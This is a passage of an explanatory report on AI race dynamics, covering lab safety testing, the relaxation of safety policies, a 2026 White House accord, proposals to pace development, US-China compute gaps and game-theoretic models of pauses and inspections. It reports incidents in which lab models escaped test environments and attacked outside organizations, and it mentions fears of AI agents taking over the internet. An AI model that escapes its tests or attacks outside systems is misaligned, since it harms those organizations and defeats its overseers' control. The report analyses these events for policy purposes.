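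It should also be easier to check than the number of Soviet missiles was. A sprint would need enormous data centers, which satellites can photograph, and Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI compute. But a hidden effort could get more compute from smuggled chips and computing time rented abroad, which are harder to count.

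## What competition does to safety work

The race models predict that labs under pressure will cut safety work. Labs could test new AI models for less time, give safety researchers less compute and fewer staff, or loosen their own rules when a rival moves first. Outsiders can check the rules because labs publish them, but they know much less about testing schedules and budgets. Most of what they do know comes from former employees and anonymous sources.

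### Less time for testing

Before a release, a lab tests whether a model can help with dangerous tasks, such as making a biological weapon, and whether it behaves as intended. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper linked the change to OpenAI's wish to stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true, so a shorter test isn't always worse. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its own full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

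*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a September 2026 New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed OpenAI executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from their tests and attacked several outside organizations, including the AI startup Hugging Face.

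The reporters saw the emails, so the warning is well documented. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from unnamed employees. It is also unclear whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attacks, or whether the deadline came from competition with other labs. OpenAI says it takes security concerns seriously and has since slowed some of its AI development.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also admitted that their models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, but OpenAI has reported the most incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the newspaper that this was partly "an OpenAI-specific problem", though he thought other labs were not much better. If labs in the same race have such different records, management matters as well as competition.

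The American government has also shortened testing, and it was more open about why. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI security because he worried it would hurt American companies in their race with China. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to test powerful models before release. The order he signed on June 2 gave it 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies can also refuse the review.

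### Less compute and fewer staff

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned the same month. He wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI has not published how much compute the team got.

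Researchers from Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful lab, have made similar complaints. Joe Benton left its safety team in late summer 2026 and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Another researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned two weeks later, warning that companies were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. Both were speaking about the whole industry, and neither statement includes figures.

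Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Without a number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the fraction is shrinking. If a lab triples its total compute and doubles its safety team's compute, safety work gets more compute than before but a smaller share of the total.

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme harms. The companies nearest the frontier got the best grades, which fits the idea that companies that are behind take more risks, although Chinese labs also publish less for the panel to grade. The institute campaigns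 for stricter rules, so it may grade harshly. The grades also can't show what any of these companies would have done without rivals.

### Rules that loosen when a rival moves first

Most leading labs publish rules about what they will do if their models become dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of danger, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders advises on which safeguards are enough, but top management can overrule it.

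In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it may adjust its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises that it will first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

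The fourth condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. The third follows the same logic as the invented payoff table, in which joining a race adds little danger once a rival has created most of it. If ten labs each added one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each might decide that its own point wasn't meaningful. The public announcement is probably the strongest protection, because a lab would have to admit it was lowering its standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's analysis, makes the more basic objection that OpenAI never says how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework isn't much of a commitment even without the clause.

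Anthropic made a bigger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which began in September 2023 as a promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy that way. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others, such as blocking help with biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

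Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one lab paused while the others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic did keep some promises that depend on what its competitors do. The two that involve delay apply to models that could replace all of its researchers or that double the pace of AI progress.

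| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a clear lead | to delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor can make such a case | to match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | to try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

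None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, where competition puts the most pressure on safety. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause, and it says the situation hasn't arisen yet. So Anthropic loosened its rule because it expected rivals to be careless, before any rival had forced it to choose. Mutual restraint in a stag hunt also breaks down through distrust.

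Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited its tests, which could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and Washington's loss of interest in safety rules. Some of the required protections may also be impossible for one company to provide alone. The think tank RAND, for example, judged that nobody can currently secure a model against spies from the most capable governments.

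People who follow these policies disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. An Anthropic employee argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that earlier versions already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the promises Anthropic abandoned include not going ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Both can be right, since a company that must publicly break a promise faces consequences that a company without one avoids. GovAI, an AI policy research group, takes a middle view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about limits to promises a company won't keep, and it values the new public reports on risk, but it worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

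### Evidence from structural biology

Researchers can't observe the AI industry without competition, but economists have studied structural biology, a field where scientists race and quality is easy to measure. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which records how precise each structure is. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit.

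In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising proteins drew more competing teams, which finished faster but produced lower-quality structures. Hill and Stein estimate that improving these structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

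Important proteins might be harder to study, so Hill and Stein compared university teams with structural genomics groups, which are large publicly funded projects whose scientists aim to map many proteins and depend much less on publishing first. If difficulty were the cause, quality should fall just as much for promising proteins in both settings. Hill and Stein found that the link between a protein's promise and lower quality was much weaker in the structural genomics groups, which suggests that the race itself lowers quality.

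This is better evidence than any of the reports from inside AI labs, because it includes people doing the same work with less reason to hurry. It still isn't a randomized experiment, and the two kinds of team may differ in other ways. Mistakes in AI can also be harder to undo. Another team can redo a low-quality protein structure later with extra work, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An AI lab might be more careful than a biologist, though, because its survival could depend on avoiding a disaster.

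### A race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a race to the top, one company shows that a careful practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, but he accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

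The best evidence for his view is that labs copy each other. Anthropic's policy came out in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic says that some companies have also adopted filters like its own, which block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

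Labs have copied each other's safety documents and filters more readily than measures that slow them down. Anthropic put its first strong safeguards in place at what it calls reasonable cost, but expects later ones to be much harder. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one. If rivals adopt the wait without a law, that will be stronger evidence for a race to the top than anything so far.

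The evidence that safety wins customers is weak. The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. The argument that safety helps companies hire is stronger. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. But a reputation for safety doesn't prevent safety researchers from leaving, as Benton's departure shows.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that a lab has to stay near the frontier to set an example, which pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei admits this tension, though he says that setting an example also works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. If the safety practices that spread are good enough to prevent a disaster, the extra speed may be worth it. Mowshowitz thinks they are far from good enough. If he is right, Anthropic has sped up the race and gained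 too little safety in return.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

A public agreement could help if each lab would do more safety work as long as its rivals did the same. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord covers the five labs with the most compute but no Chinese labs.

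Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

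The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed with officials that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

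The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei called it only "a start", and the signers wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing, so for now each company picks its own auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

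The accord also sets no limit on speed. At the signing, Trump described the technology as a contest with "a winner and a loser", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Gan used the model of three racing labs to estimate what the accord could achieve. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would take the extra compute from serving customers and also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. If they kept the same safety share but followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

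Better audits could also make each hour of safety research more useful. In Gan's model, making safety research 50% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the labs kept the same speed. But less danger gives them less reason to wait, so they speed up, which cancels about a third of the gain and leaves the chance at 59%. The starting figures are assumptions, and the model leaves out the accord's main purpose, which is for audits to catch problems. For example, an auditor could prevent a disaster by finding an unmonitored test like the one the OpenAI employees reported.

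Audits could also build trust, since labs are more likely to hold back if they can see their rivals doing the same. But companies don't have to publish the results, and when a rival keeps them private, other labs have to take its word that it passed.

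## What a company or country loses by slowing down

The White House Accord checks how carefully labs work but doesn't limit how fast they go. In the summer of 2026, people at the labs began publicly asking for a way for everyone to slow down together, because they thought anyone who slowed down alone would lose too much.

### From a statement to a plan

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A day later, more than 1,200 had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab.

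The signers wanted the option to slow down if AI began to automate AI research and progress outran people's ability to control it, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). Altman did not sign, but he said on a podcast that labs might have to pace development in a way that didn't feel like collusion or regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage (ARY News, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare*, 2026).

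Amodei went further on the weekend of September 12, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about losing control. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

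- Labs give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether the labs keep their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that each side complies.

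Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the plan, but the American and Chinese governments, which mattered most, did not. President Trump said that America was ahead of China and had to stay there (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Beijing called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Chinese complaint had some basis, because Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept its export controls and made its lead as large as possible.

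American antitrust law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Gan argues that regulators can distinguish an agreement on research speed from one on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

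On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, in which he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose the 60–90 day wait before using new models for research, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. Its six-week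 delay of a training run would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

### What one lab loses

A lab that slows down still has to pay for the computing power it has already agreed to buy. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. Anthropic is also preparing to go public. If its models fell behind, it would owe the same payments but have less revenue.

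Gan's model of three racing labs gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose one lab cuts capability research from 50% of its compute to 0.06%, the share a common rule would set for all three. With that lab nearly out of the race, the other two have slightly less to gain from speed, but they cut their share only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three followed the rule, so one lab slowing alone achieves about a quarter of that reduction.

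A lab's payoff in the model is the chance of no catastrophe times the value of its business plus its expected share of the prize, with a small discount for finishing later. The prize is worth three times each lab's business. The table shows these payoffs, with a racing lab's payoff set at 1.

| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff of the lab that slows first | Payoff of each other lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
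| All three race | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 57% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| All three slow to 0.06% | 6% | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A lab that slows down alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Its payoff falls by only a fifth, because its slowing makes everyone safer, but its rivals get the same safety benefit and one of them almost certainly wins the prize.

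A lab loses much less through partial restraint. If it cuts its research to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, and its payoff under the formula is only 1 or 2% lower than if it raced. This undermines the claim that any restraint would set a lab back too far, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 75% danger. If the danger were small, slowing down would add little safety and the lab would mostly lose ground. The formula also leaves out revenue during the race and the employees and investors who might move to a faster rival.

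### What a country loses

The measured gap between American and Chinese models is only about half a year, although American labs have far more chips. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, examined how that gap would change if America slowed down, starting from estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how much models have improved with compute in the past, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. But the Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

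Each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months of lead. If China's compute stayed the same, American labs would lose a little over three months of their lead by giving up half their compute, and about 6.5 months, or nearly all of the measured gap, by giving up three-quarters. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting the labs' compute or their use of AI for research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it.

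The loss could be smaller if Chinese labs slowed down too. ChinaTalk calls the way they follow American labs "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. Distillation is one form of drafting. Chinese labs can also wait a few months and buy training data at a fraction of the original price, copy efficiency tricks that American labs have proven, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

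If American labs kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. American research would continue in the meantime, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But the delay wouldn't slow development, so the labs would have dangerous models just as soon. Limits on compute would slow development, and Chinese labs would still benefit less from following because there would be less progress to learn from.

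*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if the leader stops altogether. Gan assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that a country six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up. For both figures to hold, about 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader's knowledge. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and must rely more on its own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed. The 12 months is an assumption, so the model shows how a halted leader could stay ahead for longer than its measured lead, but not that it would.

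### Whether drafting explains enough

The estimate of 6.5 months relies on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in the model's design rather than distillation. ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese labs have found important ways to save compute, but argues that American labs can run more experiments and also benefit from Chinese discoveries. The evidence of copying is easier to check. Anthropic reported in September that one campaign by Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, mainly about software engineering and long tasks.

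Ideas also spread without distillation, as they did after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. So if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs could still make progress for months by catching up on what American labs had already released.

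American labs are trying to stop distillation whether or not they slow down. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. ChinaTalk expects some copying to continue, because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies and customers can still see what a model does when it writes code for them. If the defenses work, America's lead should grow, but a later slowdown would have less effect on China because its labs would already have lost much of the benefit of following American labs.

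New American rules on chips could also slow Chinese labs. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that, by the Institute for Progress's estimate, remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Losing both would cut its compute by almost half, a delay of nearly three months at a little over three months per doubling of compute.

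VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company loses all its foreign compute. Small labs are more exposed than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which have stockpiled Nvidia chips. How long the delay lasts will depend partly on Huawei's chips, and Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that it would be clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

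### How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so he wants to widen the lead first. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer on how large a lead would be enough. Each time American models pull ahead, people point to another Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data.

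Qian thinks most of these matter little over the length of a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but it can't turn the extra power into useful compute without advanced chips and memory.

The opposite view is that even a small loss matters. David Sacks said that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). His conclusion follows only if a short lead can be decisive.

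Some safety rules take almost no time to follow. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at proposals that labs publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether models could help with mass-casualty attacks. Following these rules would cost very little compared with a training run. People who say every AI rule helps China are therefore wrong to treat such rules like a halt in development.

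### Pace at home or pause first

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan moves much too slowly toward international agreement and is too weak without one. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. The project wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and believes labs can make AI safe if they have more time.

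In Gan's simulations, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and to 27% if both do. The leader would be overtaken if it paused alone for longer, but a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the chance to 7%.

These figures assume that the danger ends worldwide when one country finishes developing its most advanced AI, perhaps because it can then protect everyone else. If the danger lasts until the slower country finishes too, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. In the model, a temporary pause therefore helps little unless someone can protect the world from the last country to finish.

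The risk also depends on the kind of domestic rule. Amodei's waiting period would make labs do research with older models for a while. In Gan's simulation, a rule like this lowers the leader's risk but raises the global risk if the follower keeps racing, because it slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up. This result may not apply to a wait as short as 60 to 90 days. In the same simulation, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 41% under a rule that spreads the delay more evenly by holding the leader to 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety. The AI Futures Project also prefers caps on research compute to rules that block models once they reach a dangerous ability.

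### Whom a freeze would protect

Some critics think the leaders want a slowdown because they are already winning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should set its own pace. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that new companies couldn't afford the audits and paperwork, so the biggest labs would face less competition.

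The criticism is partly right. If all labs slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and the cost of an audit burdens a small company more than it does Google. Lawmakers could exempt companies that use little compute, but that wouldn't help one trying to reach the frontier. However, a rule isn't bad for everyone else just because a company benefits from it. In Gan's model, the common rule that preserves the labs' positions is also the one that prevents most catastrophes. The criticism better supports the conclusion that the labs shouldn't choose the limits themselves.

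### What an agreement would have to measure

A promise to develop AI "carefully" is impossible to enforce, so a working agreement needs a limit that someone can check. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several possible rules, including these three:

| Rule | What it requires | What an inspector has to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute floors | Labs reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | How each lab classifies its compute, and its published safety research |
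| Pause with more safety work | Labs stop capability research and move that compute to safety | That the research has stopped and the compute really goes to safety |
| Lag on research models | Labs do capability research only with models from several months earlier | Which model the researchers are using |

A fourth rule would cap the hazard itself, which is what people care about, but nobody can measure the hazard the way they can count chips. Lifland expects decisions to block a model to remain contested for the same reason, though he still thinks the government should be able to make them.

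An inspector needs records of what a lab's chips were doing as well as a count of them, because labs use the same chips to serve customers, make models safer and make them stronger. Evaluators embedded in a lab could check those records, provided the lab can't influence the evaluators. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a strong reason to please Anthropic.

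Rival countries have accepted inspections before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Gan calculates how likely inspectors would have to be to catch cheating for an AI pause between two countries to hold. In one example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other side restarts and both get 1. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a cheater gets slightly less on average than it would by complying, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is just under 2.5. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

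The inspections have to become more frequent as the pause goes on, because inspectors have less time to catch a cheater. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats later can use more of it to catch up. The follower needs 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. After about 19 months, the necessary inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

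Requiring both countries to do the same safety research keeps the agreement worthwhile until about month 25, and halving the cost of inspections keeps it worthwhile until about month 32. But if the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is worthwhile at the original inspection cost.

The payoffs and costs in Gan's example are invented, so its dates aren't forecasts. But the example shows a problem for the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, in which America and China would pause from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centers. Five years of unlimited chip building would give either side an ever faster way to break the agreement. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 19 months if compute doubles every six months, and after 11 months if it doubles every three. A long pause would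 therefore probably have to limit the buildout as well as the research.

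## How more computing power can speed up harm

More compute can bring harm sooner if labs use it to build more capable AI and that AI does damage faster than people can prepare for it. Labs clearly use chips to build better models, though nobody knows exactly how much of their progress comes from the chips. Whether better models cause damage depends on the kind of harm. Hackers already use them to attack companies, but a trial with novices in a biology laboratory found no clear effect from using AI.

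### What labs do with more compute

A lab can use extra chips to train larger models, run more experiments or run more copies of its existing models. The number of copies matters for harm because one person with a capable model can attack a thousand companies as easily as one, if that person can pay for the computing time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

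### How much of the progress comes from compute

Labs also progress through better methods, which let them train an equally capable model with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast methods improve. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that methods become three times as efficient each year, which is a halving about every 7.5 months. Amodei guessed in 2025 that they become about four times as efficient each year, which is a halving about every six months.

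Suppose a lab's training compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, like the world's total, and its methods become three times as efficient. The lab can then train as if it had 7.8 times as much compute. Compute contributes about 1.4 doublings and the methods about 1.6, so compute accounts for roughly 46% of the progress. With the other two estimates, its share is 41% or 48%.

These shares are much less certain than they look. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change the estimates of progress in methods by close to a factor of ten. MIRI, a research institute that warns of AI catastrophe, estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that the gain from better methods is 16 to 60 times a year, which would cut compute's share to between 19% and 26%. But that estimate measures how quickly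 labs match an ability that another lab has already shown, which is easier than achieving it first.

Dividing the credit between chips and methods may also be a mistake, because some methods work well only with a lot of compute. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarizes tests of many known methods by MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing. Most methods gave small gains that were the same at any scale, but most of the past decade's efficiency gains came from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. Those methods would have achieved far less without extra chips, so the 46% probably understates how much labs' progress depended on compute.

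The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarizes Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Argon scored above the trend on the index of 92 tests that the company uses to track its models, and Google DeepMind credited this to more investment and compute. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, the company found no significant speed-up from AI doing AI research. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of the changes.

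Six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he attributed the company's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement. Google had released several more models by then, so both accounts could be right. Neither is strong evidence, because one rests on 12 people's opinions and the other comes from an executive promoting his products. Self-improvement wouldn't make compute less important, since an AI doing research needs chips to run on. A manager at Google DeepMind wrote that self-improvement speeds up when a team asks for time on Argon instead of raw chips.

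### What a faster buildout does to the timetable

Gan's model of the takeoff period can show how the growth of compute affects the date when AI surpasses human scientists. The speed of progress in the model is:

speed = research productivity × √(research share × total compute)

Research productivity depends only on how capable the lab's current model is. The speed of progress grows with the square root of the compute the lab uses for research, so doubling that compute makes progress 41% faster, and quadrupling it doubles the speed.

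The takeoff can be measured in units of research, each equal to what the lab completes in a month with its starting compute. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's baseline, so the amount of research per month doubles every 12 months. Over the 18 months of the race, the lab completes 12/0.693 × (2.83 − 1), or about 31.7 units. The takeoff requires the same amount of research at any speed, so if the lab's compute stopped growing when the takeoff began, it would complete one unit a month and need 31.7 months.

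| How fast compute grows | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 3 months | 50% | 13.3 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | 50% | 18 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | 25% | 22.1 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 50% | 22.5 months |
| Doesn't grow | 50% | 31.7 months |

The 18-month and 22.1-month figures come from Gan's paper, and the other three are new calculations from its equations. Halving the growth rate of compute delays the end of the takeoff by about as much as halving the research share, and stopping compute growth delays it by more than a year.

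All of these dates depend on assumed parameters, and the most important is the assumption that the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute. If speed rose in proportion to compute, a lab whose compute stopped growing would need about 61 months instead of 31.7. If it took four times the compute to make progress 41% faster, the lab would need only about 24 months. Nobody has measured which of these relationships is most accurate for AI that can do its own research.

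By Gan's equations, stopping the growth of compute gives safety researchers almost 14 more months but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 63%. In Gan's model, danger comes partly from each step up in capability and partly from each month that a dangerous AI model is in use. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But when compute stops growing, the lab also uses its most dangerous AI models for much longer, which offsets part of the benefit.

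The common rule that adds at most 12 months to the takeoff does better than the freeze, with a 47% chance of catastrophe, because it slows labs mostly at the start, when their models are less dangerous. The model favors the freeze by assuming that a chip shortage doesn't slow safety research.

### Hacking tests

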